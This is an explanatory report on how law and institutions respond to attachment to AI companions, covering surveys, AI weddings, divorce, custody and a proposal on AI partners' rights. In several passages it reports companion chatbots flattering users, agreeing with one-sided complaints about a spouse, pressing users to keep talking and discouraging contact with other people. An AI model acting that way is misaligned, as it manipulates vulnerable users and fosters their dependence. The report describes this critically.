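# How law and institutions respond to human attachment to AI companions

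## AI companions, the people attached to them and the law that applies

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs, or a person uses, for an ongoing personal relationship. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known, and Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) also lists Candy.AI and Nomi.AI. Many people form the same sort of relationship with a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI built mainly for practical tasks. Users describe these chatbots as friends, confidants, partners and sometimes spouses. Courts, legislatures, regulators and the companies themselves now have to decide what legal effect, if any, these attachments have, and what a company owes the people who form them.

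In the 1950s, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the term "parasocial interaction" for the one-sided closeness that audiences felt with radio and television performers. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to chatbots in *How AI Companionship Develops*, noting that chatbots, unlike those performers, reply to the user.

### How a companion works

An AI companion is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The model keeps nothing from one exchange to the next. A persona and a memory system make it look like someone in particular. The persona is the named character, with its personality and remembered history, that the chatbot presents to the user. In practice, much of it is a written description of who the character is, how it talks and its relationship to the user. The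 memory system saves old messages, or short notes drawn from them, and inserts a selection into the text that the model receives each time the user writes.

Suppose a woman tells her AI companion, "Daniel", on Monday that she has a job interview on Thursday and that interviews make her feel sick. The software stores a one-line note. On Thursday evening she opens the app and types "hi". The model receives a page of text that she never sees, containing a description of Daniel (affectionate, a little dry), the note about the interview, the last few messages, the date and her "hi". It will most likely reply as Daniel, asking how the interview went and whether she managed to eat breakfast. The system was not thinking about her between Monday and Thursday. To her, though, it is the message an attentive partner would have sent, and some months of such messages amount to a shared history.

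Many users know that their companions are software. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied the Reddit community r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, whose members advise one another to have the chatbot describe its own style, save the description and paste it back whenever the replies drift. One member made a document of random numbers for mood, health and sleep so that the character would vary from day to day. A woman named Kay, who has moved her "husband" Jack from Replika to other AI tools, told Axios that people like her know what they are getting into: "We're lonely, not stupid."

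Users do not control their companions. The operator, meaning the company that offers a companion to the public, can replace the model, restrict what the persona may do, and delete or lose the memory. After a glitch wiped a long conversation, one member of the Reddit community wrote, "He has no memory left." In *The Governance of Intimacy*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the terms of service and privacy policies of six romantic AI platforms, three Western and three Chinese, give companies broad powers to remove content or close accounts at their discretion. Under the terms for Grok, whose companion character is called Ani, the company can notify users outside Europe of new terms by changing the date at the top of the document.

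### Who becomes attached, and how many

Attachment here means a bond the user feels with a companion that makes separation from it distressing. Emotional dependence is attachment that the user cannot easily reduce and that displaces other relationships or activities. Many people use a chatbot for personal matters without becoming attached or dependent, and many attached users feel friendship but not romance. Surveys measure all of these, but headlines tend to treat them as the same thing.

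The most detailed recent American figures come from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center that the university paid for. YouGov interviewed 4,268 adult internet users in May 2026 to find 1,000 "AI companion users", who made up 27% of adult internet users (Elon University, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*). The label is broad. It covers anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, the most common of which, at 66%, was amusement or entertainment. Multiplying the survey's percentages for these users by 27% gives a rough share of all adults online.

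| Answer | AI companion users | All adult internet users (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Use: advice on personal matters | 38% | about 10% |
| Use: companionship when lonely | 20% | about 5% |
| Attachment: feels emotionally connected to at least one AI tool | 36% | about 10% |
| Attachment: would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot" | 24% | about 6% |
| Romance: romantic chat | 9% | about 2% |

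A separate poll supports the lower numbers. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, asked US adults what they ever use chatbots for. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% named emotional support or advice and 4% named companionship, close to the 10% and 5% calculated above. Young adults are considerably more likely to get emotional support from chatbots, as Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports. The difference between 27% and 4% therefore comes almost entirely from the surveys asking different questions.

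Survey figures diverge most on romance. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage, and the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Secret soulmates?* (2026). The Institute for Family Studies' *Don't Let AI Teach Young People About Romance* (2026) reports that one in seven young adults in committed relationships regularly interacts with a romantic AI companion. That is hard to reconcile with the Elon figures. People of that age are roughly a fifth of American adults, so even if every user of romantic chat in the Elon survey were under 31, the share in the age group would be about 12%, and that counts any romantic chat in six months, not regular use. The two surveys probably asked about different things. Some widely repeated figures do not measure personal experience. Tom's Guide's *Study*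 cites a finding from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, that one in five students had had a romantic relationship with an AI or knew someone who had, so one such student in a class of thirty could lead all thirty to answer yes.

Masahiro Yamada, a family sociologist at Chuo University, ran a widely reported survey of 8,200 people in Japan aged 20 to 59. Among those who had used AI for personal purposes, 16.7% said there were times when they thought they were in love with it (2.6% "often", 6.6% "sometimes" and 7.5% "rarely"). The Yomiuri newspaper reported the result in May 2026, and Asia Business Daily's *My Ideal Type Who Says What I Want to Hear* relayed it. By September, a Chinese report, National Business Daily's *32岁女子与AI"男友"在日本举行婚礼！专家警告* (2026), had applied the "nearly 17%" to the whole sample. The share among all Japanese adults of that age must be lower,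 since not all of them have used AI for personal purposes.

The other survey is by Dentsu, Japan's largest advertising company, which paid for it and ran it online in June 2025. Dentsu's *「対話型 AI」に感情を共有できる人は 64.9% 「親友」「母」に並ぶ“第 3の仲間”に* (2025) describes conversational AI in its title as a "third companion" alongside the best friend and the mother. Dentsu asked 1,000 people aged 12 to 69 who used such an AI at least weekly whether they felt *aichaku* (attachment) toward it, and 67.6% did, including those who felt it "somewhat". The Japanese word also covers fondness for objects. Only 20.7% of Dentsu's screening sample of 40,000 were weekly users, so the attached users make up about 14% of that age range. Giving the AI its own name is a stricter sign of a personal bond, and 26.2% of the attached users had done so, which is under 4% of the age range. The survey also combines adults and children.

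The best figures on American minors measure use. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports a survey of teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025, in which 57% had used chatbots to search for information, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. It does not show how many would be distressed to lose the chatbot. Evidence of dependence among teenagers comes from people who chose to describe it. At the CHI 2026 conference, researchers from Drexel University and elsewhere presented an analysis of teenagers' Reddit posts about relying too heavily on companion chatbots. An article on the study, 山下 (2026), *週89時間利用も……「AIキャラチャット」依存の10代たち 「やめたい」と思っても抜け出せないワケ*, reports use of up to 89 hours a week by teenagers who wanted to stop. Such accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

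Some people go as far as holding a symbolic marriage, a wedding ceremony that creates no legal status. Yurina Noguchi, aged 32, held one in western Japan in 2025 with a persona called Klaus, which appeared on her phone screen at the altar. The planner told reporters that he arranges at least one wedding a month to a virtual character, according to Psychiatric Times' *Falling in Love With a Chatbot* (2026). Another Japanese woman, under the pseudonym Uki Yura, gave ChatGPT the traits of her ideal husband and ten days later asked it to propose, which it did.

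### The r/MyBoyfriendIsAI study

Surveys count the people in these relationships but reveal little about how the relationships go. Pataranutaporn and colleagues, most of them at the MIT Media Lab, studied this through r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, an adults-only Reddit community of more than 27,000 members. They collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts from its founding in December 2024 to August 2025 and analyzed them in two ways. First, they used an algorithm to group the posts into six clusters by similarity of meaning, had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, draft a description of each cluster, and checked the descriptions. Second, they used the same model to label every post on 19 points, such as the platform, the benefits and the harms it mentions.

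The largest cluster, about 20% of posts, consists of pictures of human and AI couples. About 17% of posts concern coping with model updates and loss, and 12% concern community support. Relationships that began by accident, typically during work or a creative project, are described in 10.2% of all posts, and those begun deliberately in 6.5%. ChatGPT and other OpenAI systems appear in 36.7% of posts, Character.AI in 2.6% and Replika in 1.6%, though Replika users have their own forum. The model classified 25.4% of posts as describing a clear net benefit to the writer's life and 3.0% as describing a clear net harm. It identified emotional dependence or addiction in 9.5%, avoidance of real relationships in 4.3% and suicidal thoughts in 1.7%.

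These are shares of posts, so a member who writes five popular posts counts five times, and popular posts in a forum that exists to support such relationships will lean favorable. Some of the shares also treat missing information as an answer. The much-quoted finding that 72.1% of users are single combines posts by single people with posts that mention no human partner. When the researchers repeated the labeling with a second model, GPT-5-nano, the two models agreed only moderately, and where a post could carry several labels, the overlap averaged about half. The study is good evidence of what attached users talk about but weak evidence of how often attachment helps or hurts.

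### How operators earn money

The simplest source of income is the subscription. Asia Business Daily's *Endless Conversation, Satisfying Distance* describes a user of the Japanese app Loverse who pays 2,480 yen a month to chat with a character named Miku. Loverse characters have jobs and hobbies and do not reply immediately during their "work hours". Some operators charge extra for intimacy. Replika, for example, has long reserved its romantic relationship setting for paying customers. Operators also gain from longer use, which lets them show more advertising, if they sell it, and gives them more conversations for training the next model. Companies track engagement, meaning how long and how often people use a product.

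*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that operators have strong incentives to increase time spent, messages and return visits, and that this pushes models toward flattery and remembering personal details, which deepens attachment. A chatbot that behaves in ways that build a personal bond with the user is called relationship-seeking. The incentive to increase use has a limit, though, because every reply uses computing power, and under a flat monthly fee the heaviest users are the most expensive to serve. Attachment is profitable mainly because attached customers do not cancel. Someone who tires of a film service can switch to a similar one, but no competitor sells the same companion with the same two years of history. One member of the Reddit community had applied for 13-hour work shifts to pay for an AI partner that ran on a subscriber-only model.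 Another asked whether the price would rise beyond what they could afford.

Users notice some of the pressure. In the Elon survey, 27% of companion users said that their bot at times wants to keep them talking, and 6% said that it discourages them from talking with other people. Such behavior can be manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of informing it, even if the user enjoys the conversation. This complicates matters for the law, which usually acts only after someone complains, because users who enjoy the conversation may not complain.

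### Four legal tools

No single body of law covers attachment to an AI. Disputes so far have drawn on four areas of law, and each gives a different kind of person a claim against a different party.

Family status is the oldest of these legal categories. A status such as spouse carries rights and duties, including inheritance, support and a say in medical decisions. Both parties to a marriage must have legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Humans and corporations have it but chatbots do not, so a symbolic marriage to a chatbot does not change a person's legal marital status. A companion can still matter in family law without being a party, for instance when a human spouse objects to it.

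Consumer protection and product liability law cover what the seller does and sells, not the user's relationship with the companion. Consumer law forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, and a regulator can enforce it without any injured user coming forward. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause. Lawyers who use it against a chatbot company have to establish that the chatbot is a product, that its design was defective and that the design caused the harm. Both kinds of law are better suited to cases of death or deceptive marketing than to the grief of an adult whose companion's personality changed overnight.

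Data protection law governs the chats. Zhan and colleagues used the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and its Californian and Chinese counterparts to guide their review of the six platforms. All six may use conversations to train or improve their systems, and only three let users refuse. Nomi's terms allow it to use users' content in a financing, sale or transfer of the service. The rights to delete one's data and to obtain a copy are therefore useful, and a copy would help a user rebuild a persona elsewhere, but neither right gives the user a claim to the model that generated the persona's replies.

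The newest legal tool is the statute written specifically for AI companions. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires an operator to disclose that the user is talking to an AI when a reasonable person could be misled, and adds protections for vulnerable users. Shi and colleagues want such laws to clearly cover general-purpose assistants as well, and survey data support this: 83% of the companion users in the Elon survey had used ChatGPT in the past six months, while 8% had used Character.AI. Companion statutes also differ in who may enforce them. Some leave enforcement to the state, while others include a private right of action, which lets injured individuals sue without waiting for a regulator. The rules differ most sharply by the user's age. A legislature can ban a product for children far more easily than it can restrict adults' attachments, but a rule for minors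 works only if the operator knows which users are minors. This has led to growing reliance on age assurance, which means any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. Age assurance requires adults to give still more personal information to companies that already hold their private conversations.

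## AI partners in marriage and divorce law today

Some attached users hold weddings with their AI companions that closely resemble ordinary weddings but have no legal effect. AI companions matter more in divorce, where a human spouse can complain about them.

### The weddings

Yurina Noguchi, a call-center operator, broke off her engagement to her human fiancé after asking ChatGPT for advice about their fraught relationship, according to Reuters' *AI romance blooms as Japan woman weds virtual partner of her dreams* (2025). Some months later she asked ChatGPT on a whim whether it knew Klaus, a video game character. By trial and error she got it to reproduce his way of talking, and from this she made her own version, Lune Klaus Verdure. When she asked whether an AI could really love a human, it replied, "AI or not, I could never not love you," according to Information Age's *Japanese woman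 marries AI boyfriend*. She accepted a marriage proposal soon afterwards.

Reuters photographed the wedding on October 27, 2025, in Okayama. The Financial News' *I Married an AI Character Created with ChatGPT* (2025) dates a ceremony to July, so there may have been two. Staff attended to Noguchi's gown, hair and make-up, and she stood in one half of the frame for the pictures. During the ceremony she wore augmented-reality glasses, which add digital images to the wearer's view, faced a phone on a small easel and mimed placing a ring on the groom's finger. She had not given Klaus a voice, so Naoki Ogasawara, who specializes in weddings to virtual characters, read out the text ChatGPT had generated for him.

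Noguchi said she wanted Klaus "as someone to support me as I live my life properly." She told Reuters that she had borderline personality disorder, and that her outbursts and impulses to harm herself had stopped since the relationship began, after visits to doctors and time off work had not resolved them. This is her own account, and nobody can know how she would have fared without Klaus. She also saw a danger in the relationship. She cut her ChatGPT use from a peak of more than 10 hours a day to under two, and because Klaus had once told her that she could easily take time off work, she added instructions not to indulge her.

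Jacob van Lier, a 60-year-old Dutch psychologist, "married" Aiva, a persona he had created in Replika, on February 14, 2025, at the Next Nature Museum in Eindhoven. According to Next Nature's *Digital partnerships*, the ceremony was part of the opening of the museum's Digital Wellness Center. Van Lier spoke his vows into a microphone and a generated voice answered. Some people think the wedding was more recent because IBTimes UK's *Psychologist Marries AI Wife In Front Of 500 Guests* (2026) brought the story to new readers in June 2026.

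The man who held a wedding with the chatbot Aiva usually spends half an hour a day with it. In Next Nature's *AI-Love*, he says that he is too busy to want a living partner and that he doesn't mind the software talking to thousands of other people. Dolanay reports in *‘Till a technical error do us part’* that he saw the wedding as a natural step after two years together, but agreed with critics who called it "bizarre and crazy". The Dutch Data Protection Authority has warned against using chatbots as friends or partners, because their replies can mislead or harm vulnerable people and they do not make clear enough that they are not human.

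Such weddings predate ChatGPT. In 2018 Akihiko Kondo, a Japanese school worker, held one with Hatsune Miku, a virtual pop singer. Kondo has credited her with helping him out of a depression that followed bullying at work. He told Reuters that he was still happily married and shared his meals at home with a life-sized figurine of her. Crypton Future Media, which owns the rights to Miku, declined to comment on the marriage. Noguchi's Klaus also began as another company's character, so a user can "marry" a character without its owner having any say.

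Many people with AI partners want others to take the relationship seriously. Thakker (2025), on a Berkeley law journal's blog, describes a man named Travis, who downloaded a companion app mostly out of curiosity and later had a digital wedding with his companion, Lily Rose. He now speaks up for people like himself, who he says are "not just a bunch of shut-in weirdos."

### The trade in ceremonies

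A few small businesses cater to this wish. Yasuyuki Sakurai, a wedding planner in Japan with more than 20 years of experience, told Reuters that almost all his inquiries now come from people who want to marry virtual characters. One client, a 33-year-old woman, flew in from Australia to marry a manga character because she could not find such a service at home.

The American trade in AI weddings is smaller. Parham (2026), in *People Are ‘Marrying’ Chatbots. These Lawmakers Want to Stop Them*, interviewed Kevin Breen, a licensed officiant at a Las Vegas chapel that sells themed weddings. In 2025 a Californian woman called him about marrying her chatbot, the first such request he had received. The wedding had not taken place by August 2026. Andrea Hopf founded a planning service, 3M Events, after her AI companion proposed to her in November 2024 with an AI-generated picture of a ring. Character.AI,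 Kindroid and Replika users can exchange vows inside the app at no extra cost.

A platform called OpenVows sells a $15 "certificate of commitment" that, according to its website, makes a private relationship "officially recognized". No public authority in the United States recognizes the certificate. It is only a keepsake, and a buyer who takes the phrase literally has paid for a status that the seller cannot give. That buyer's complaint would fall under consumer protection law, not family law.

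### The rule that denies the ceremonies legal effect

Marriage in Japan, the Netherlands and the United States requires two people who both consent. A chatbot is not a person and cannot consent. Legal personhood alone would not make it eligible, since corporations are legal persons and cannot marry.

Consent means that each party understands what marriage is and freely agrees to it. Klaus's acceptance was text from a model that Noguchi had coached to talk like Klaus and had instructed on how to treat her. If such text counted, any user could obtain a spouse's consent by typing an instruction. It is also unclear whose consent it would be, because the model behind the persona plays other characters for other users at the same time, and OpenAI, which runs the model, has not agreed to the marriage.

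Marriage to an AI fails at a different point in each of the three legal systems. In Japan, a wedding ceremony has no legal effect by itself, even between two humans. Under the Civil Code, a marriage begins when the couple notify the local authority, normally on a form signed by both of them and two adult witnesses. It is void if either of them has no intention to marry. Noguchi's ceremony therefore had the same legal force as any other Japanese wedding ceremony, but she can never file the form.

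The Dutch Civil Code allows two people of the same or different sex to marry, and requires them to declare before a registrar that they take each other as spouses and will faithfully fulfill the duties that the law attaches to marriage. The museum ceremony could not meet that rule because only one person took part, although Dolanay's article calls van Lier "officially married". In January 2026 a court in Zwolle applied the rule strictly to a human couple, holding that their April 2025 wedding had not made them married because the declaration about marital duties was missing. A friend acting as registrar for the day had used ChatGPT to write a speech with a lighter tone, and the speech left the declaration out, as Dutch News' *Dutch couple are “not married” due to ChatGPT speech fail* (2026) reports. CP24's *‘I don’t’: AI wedding vows fall foul of Dutch law* (2026) also covered the ruling.

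American marriage law is state law. California's Family Code describes marriage as a civil contract between two persons capable of consenting to it, and requires a license and a ceremony. Nevada's statute similarly requires the consent of parties "capable in law of contracting." Breen could therefore perform a wedding between a woman and her chatbot, but the county clerk could not issue the license that would give it legal effect. A few states, among them Colorado and Texas, recognize common-law marriage, which needs neither license nor ceremony but still depends on an agreement between two people. Existing law thus already excludes marriage to an AI, though legislators in several states want to write that exclusion into statute, and a few scholars would grant AI partners some rights.

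Noguchi is therefore legally single. She could marry a human without divorcing Klaus, and if she died without a will, her relatives would inherit and Klaus could not. For the same reason, a married person who holds a wedding with a chatbot does not commit bigamy, though their spouse may still want a divorce.

### Whether an affair with an AI is adultery

Whether a relationship with an AI counts as adultery hardly matters in much of the United States, because every state allows no-fault divorce, in which a spouse need only show that the marriage has broken down. California has allowed only no-fault divorce since 1970. Many states, however, also keep fault grounds such as adultery and cruelty, and in those states a finding of fault can cost a spouse money. In Virginia, a spouse who has committed adultery usually loses the right to ongoing support.

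Potts notes in *Virtual Infidelity* that most states define adultery as sexual contact or intercourse between a married person and someone other than the spouse. A conversation does not meet that definition. Potts relies on *Keeler v. Keeler*, a 2010 Virginia circuit court ruling in which the plaintiff had found sexually explicit images and e-mails on the family computer. The court held that the allegations did not give enough detail about the time, place and circumstances of any sexual encounter. *Keeler* concerned a suspected human lover and the detail a complaint must contain, so it does not decide whether a relationship with an AI can be adultery. It does show that a judge who applies Virginia's rule will look for a physical meeting, which an affair with a chatbot does not involve.

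Courts can change the legal definition of adultery. In 2003 the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a wife's sexual relationship with another woman was not adultery, because the word meant intercourse between a man and a woman. The court overruled that decision in 2021, widening the group of people with whom a spouse can commit adultery. Extending the definition to software would be a larger step, because the affair would not involve another person.

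A spouse who only exchanges messages with a chatbot commits no offense under the adultery statutes of Michigan, Wisconsin or Oklahoma. Futurism, a technology news site, pointed out that adultery is still a felony in these states, but all three statutes require sexual intercourse with another person.

An injured spouse might do better with a different fault ground. In a state that keeps cruelty or desertion as grounds, someone who stops speaking to their spouse and spends every evening with an AI companion could face a claim on either one. The chatbot would be part of the evidence, but the claim would rest on how the person treated their spouse, as it would if they had spent those evenings gambling.

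Some legal systems also let a wronged spouse sue the lover. 김 (2026), in *남편이 사람 아닌 것과 바람 났습니다…어떻게 받아들여야*, reports an anonymous post by a South Korean woman who looked through her husband's phone and found declarations of love to a Gemini persona he called Jeongmin. He told her not to make a fuss about role-play. She complained that she could not even bring the damages claim that Korean law allows against a human mistress. Other users doubted her story, but she was right about the law, because a persona cannot be a defendant. Suing the operator would also be difficult. North Carolina, one of the few American states that still allow such suits, permits them only against natural persons, not companies.

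### How common such divorces are

Lawyers see these cases. In Washingtonian's *How AI Chatbots Are Wrecking Some Marriages Around DC* (2026), one practitioner recalled the early 2010s, when World of Warcraft guilds and late-night chats in Words With Friends strained marriages. A chatbot can also cause conflict without being a rival lover. A woman who had been with her partner for nearly 15 years told Futurism that the partner would complain about her to ChatGPT on speakerphone where she could hear, and that ChatGPT would agree. The two are now fighting over divorce and custody.

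The figures in circulation are much weaker evidence than these accounts. The most repeated one is that Los Angeles lawyers handle three to five "AI infidelity" divorces a week. Antonio Jimenez, a Florida lawyer who writes for the legal-marketing site divorce.law, attributed it to different sources in three 2026 articles. *AI 'Virtual Infidelity' Hits 3-5 LA Divorces Weekly* credits Futurism. *AI Chatbot 'Infidelity' Cited in 3-5 LA Divorces Weekly* credits The Week, whose article, *How AI chatbots are ending marriages*, does not contain the number. *AI Chatbot 'Virtual Infidelity' Drives 3-5 LA Divorces/Week Under SB 243* credits two law firms and dates the filings to April 2026. Potts traces the figure to a page that one of those firms, Hayat Family Law, published in June 2025, so it is probably one firm's estimate that later writers have repeated as new. Court files could not confirm it,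 because Californians filing for divorce normally give only "irreconcilable differences" as the reason.

British claims have a similar weakness. The Week reports that Divorce Online, a company that sells help with divorce applications, said more of its clients were describing an "emotional or romantic attachment" to an app. Some versions of the claim add that these clients cite "unreasonable behaviour", but England and Wales abolished that ground in April 2022. Applicants there now state only that the marriage has broken down irretrievably, so clients may well have told the company about chatbots but had no reason to prove their accounts to a judge. Scotland and Northern Ireland still allow divorce for a spouse's behavior.

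### Money spent on a companion

In California, a no-fault state, an AI affair can matter because of the rules on marital property. Most property that spouses acquire during a marriage is community property, which belongs to both equally, and each spouse owes the other a duty of good faith in managing it. If one spouse hides or transfers an asset in breach of that duty, a court can award the injured spouse half of the asset plus legal fees under section 1101 of the Family Code. If the breach involved fraud, oppression or malice, the court can award the whole asset.

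Jimenez gives the example of a venture capitalist in the Brentwood district of Los Angeles who spent $2,700 a month on companion subscriptions and extra features. Potts traces this figure to Hayat Family Law too, and no named case supports it, so it is best taken as an illustration. A better documented example is a woman called Ayrin, whom Kashmir Hill interviewed for The New York Times. She fell in love with a ChatGPT persona and paid $200 a month for a premium account, according to FlowingData. The table applies the California rule to both amounts.

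| Monthly spending | One year's spending | Award of half, one year | Award of the whole, three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2,400 | $1,200 | $7,200 |
| $2,700 | $32,400 | $16,200 | $97,200 |

Jimenez writes that a spouse who hid spending of the larger sum for several years could face a five- or six-figure order. A six-figure order would require more than three years of such spending and a finding of fraud, oppression or malice. If the spending was $200 a month, a few hours of a lawyer's time could cost more than the award for a year of it.

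The spouse who paid could also reasonably argue that married people buy many things only one of them enjoys, such as golf memberships and concert tickets, and that a subscription at the market price is not a gift to a lover. The other spouse's claim is stronger if the spending was secret or large for the household's income. Most users' companions cost far less than Ayrin's, so money will be a minor item in their divorces. Ayrin's own marriage ended for another reason. By the end of March she was barely using ChatGPT, and she asked her husband for a divorce after developing feelings for a man who also had an AI partner.

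### Custody

Judges decide custody according to the best interests of the child, and lawyers disagree about how much a parent's AI relationship should count. According to Futurism, one lawyer, Palmer, told WIRED that judges would probably question the judgment of a parent who has intimate discussions with a chatbot, and would ask how that parent spends time with the child. Jimenez thinks private use is rarely relevant unless it affects parenting, for example if a parent neglects supervision or lets a child use an unmoderated companion. Jimenez's view fits the legal test better because the test is about the child. But Palmer may be right about what happens in court, since a judge who finds the relationship strange has wide discretion over how to weigh it.

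Evidence makes these disputes unusually painful because a companion app may hold every word of the relationship, including complaints about the spouse and remarks about the children, whereas a human affair leaves hotel bills and scattered messages. The other side can request the app's records through discovery, the formal exchange of evidence before trial. Jimenez warns that logging in to a spouse's account without permission can break privacy and wiretapping laws.

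### Couples who write their own rule

Some couples try to use prenuptial agreements to settle questions about AI partners that the law leaves open. Hello Prenup, an American company that sells these agreements online, keeps receiving requests to extend infidelity clauses to AI. 爱范儿's *这年头结婚，还得防着对象和AI出轨* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Business Insider story, describes one such clause. It covers knowing and intentional interaction with an AI system whose main purpose is to build or maintain a romantic or sexual relationship. Its examples include sexual role-play and declarations of exclusive love. Proving the main purpose could be hard, since many of these relationships begin by accident.

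Whether a court would enforce the clause depends on the state. According to 爱范儿, a Kentucky appeals court upheld an agreement that counted any contact with other women outside work, including in video games, as infidelity. In *Diosdado v. Diosdado* (2002), a California appeals court refused to enforce a promise to pay $50,000 for an affair, because a penalty for infidelity conflicts with no-fault divorce. An AI clause with a penalty would probably fail there for the same reason.

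Even where such a clause is valid, it binds only the two people who signed it and treats involvement with a companion as the conduct of one of them. Family law in general considers an attachment to an AI companion when it costs a spouse money, affects a child or breaks a promise, but gives the companion no status in these disputes. It also gives the attached person no claim for losing a companion. Van Lier, for example, would have none if he lost Aiva, because nobody else's marriage, money or child would be involved.

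## A proposal to recognize AI partners, right by right

Anyone who wants the law to treat an AI companion as a spouse has to say which spousal rights the companion should have and what would follow from granting them. Inyoung Cheong, a 2026 fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, examines these questions in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026). Cheong uses "marriage" to mean the bundle of legal rights that a state gives a recognized couple, and leaves aside whether society should tolerate bonds with an AI and whether they are marriages in some deeper sense. Cheong also assumes a companion far safer, more reliable and more emotionally capable than any on sale today. This assumption favors recognition, but Cheong still rejects marital status for AI and would use narrower rights to meet the needs that lead people to ask for it.

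### Brad, Amer and Christopher

Cheong tests the idea on an invented case. Brad, a wealthy novelist, broke with his family long ago. In his mid-forties, badly depressed, he pays a company called Dotori five million dollars for a companion with a lifetime warranty. The companion names itself Amer. It plans his days, proofreads his manuscripts and becomes his lover. Brad worries about causing it stress.

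When Brad is 63, his estranged brother and sister-in-law die in a skiing accident, and he adopts their three-year-old son, Christopher, whom he has never met. Human nannies do the physical work. Amer designs the boy's lessons and, when Christopher is seven, obtains the license that Maine, in the story, requires for a "nanny bot" to mind children alone. By the time Christopher is twelve, Brad's hands tremble and he forgets words. He has to update his will, and he wants to name Amer on every form that asks who will make decisions for him. Then Christopher's maternal grandparents sue for custody, accusing Brad of psychological abuse and of keeping them from the boy. Their lawyers demand 28 years of Amer's records.

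### The argument from choice

The strongest argument for recognition comes from *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision in which the US Supreme Court required every state to marry same-sex couples. One of the Court's grounds was that choosing whom to marry is part of individual autonomy. If so, a defender of AI marriage can ask why the state may forbid a choice that harms nobody else.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, made this argument weeks after the decision in the Slate article *Humans Should Be Able to Marry Robots* (2015). He holds that the right belongs to the human who chooses, so the robot needs no rights. His case depends almost entirely on autonomy, one of the four reasons the Court gave for protecting marriage. He finds a second reason, the Court's praise of the two-person union, ambiguous because a robot is not a person but might well relieve loneliness.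 He concedes that the other two, the protection of children and the many legal benefits attached to marriage, weigh against him.

AI researcher David Levy predicted in 2007 that people would marry robots by 2050. In Choi's interview *Humans Marrying Robots?*, Levy says that marriage will be whatever the partners want it to be, and that what matters is the person's experience, whatever the partner is. Asked on another occasion whether someone who would marry a robot was deluded, he replied that a robot that acts as if it loves you is surely better than misery, according to Scientific American's *Not Tonight, Dear, I Have to Reboot*. One person who unintentionally fell in love with an AI wrote an online petition, *Legalize AI Human Marriage for Consenting Adults*, objecting that the law denies the pair the protection it gives human couples.

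In *Robot Love*, Margaret Ryznar, a family law professor at Indiana University, maps the consequences of marriages between humans and robots without advocating them. Like Marchant, she sees the central question as whether the issue is the robot's rights or the human's right to choose a robot. She adds that a state might refuse to recognize these marriages on public policy grounds, for instance because it did not want a substitute for marriage between humans.

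The argument from choice shows that the state should leave Brad alone, which it already does. But marriage also binds hospitals, relatives, courts, pension funds and tax offices, none of which chose Amer. The couples in *Obergefell* also wanted recognition, but each consisted of two people who could take on a spouse's duties along with the benefits. The petition's title refers to consenting adults, but a marriage between a person and an AI includes only one.

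Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, told Parham that the sensible approach to AI rights is to consider them one at a time, asking whom each would help and whom it might hurt. Four possible rights come up in Brad's story.

### Medical decisions

In most states, if a patient cannot speak for themselves and has not named anyone to make medical decisions, doctors turn first to the spouse. That default matters most to people whose relatives would shut their partner out. After Sharon Kowalski suffered a severe brain injury in a 1983 car accident, her parents became her guardians and excluded her partner, Karen Thompson. Thompson took nearly eight years to win guardianship. Cheong cites the case as an example of what drove the campaign for same-sex marriage.

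Brad can still sign documents, so he does not need the default, but the documents require a human. A health-care power of attorney lets a person name an agent to decide for them, but Maine, like other states that follow the uniform act on health-care decisions, defines that agent as an individual. Colorado offers a broader tool, the designated beneficiary agreement, in which two unmarried adults choose rights from a list. Under Colorado Revised Statutes' *Effects and applicability of a designated beneficiary agreement*, the list includes hospital visits, medical decisions, priority for appointment as guardian, inheritance without a will and the right to sue for wrongful death. But under Colorado Revised Statutes' *Requirements for a valid designated beneficiary agreement*, both parties must be at least 18 and competent to make a contract, which rules Amer out.

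Cheong writes that powers of attorney and advance directives can partly secure Brad's wish to have Amer decide. This somewhat overstates what the documents can do, because a human agent would make the decision. Brad could write instructions on foreseeable questions such as hospice care, name an agent and tell that agent to consult Amer. An agent has to follow the patient's known wishes, so Amer's record of them would carry weight.

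This works only for people who have somebody to name. About one American adult in four reports estrangement from a close relative, and clinicians call patients with no family or friend to speak for them "unbefriended". Thakker argues that the law trusts a spouse because a spouse is presumably the person closest to the patient, and that an AI companion in which someone has confided for years may be the best source on their wishes. Decisions for an unbefriended patient otherwise often fall to a guardian or a hospital committee that has never met them, so there is a strong case for at least considering what the companion has recorded.

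Letting the companion decide is different because its operator would have money at stake. A company that charges by the month earns more the longer the patient lives. Dotori, which took five million dollars at the start and owes upkeep for life, saves money when Brad dies. The uniform act already bars a nursing home's owners and staff from acting as agent for a resident unless they are related, and the same concern applies here. An update could also change Amer's answer between the day Brad signs and the day the doctors ask.

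### Property and inheritance

A surviving spouse inherits when there is no will, can usually claim a share even if the will leaves them nothing, and pays no federal estate tax on what they receive. Lawmakers wrote these rules for survivors who need food and housing. Amer needs only electricity, hardware and maintenance, which Dotori supplies, so a bequest to Amer is in practice a payment to Dotori.

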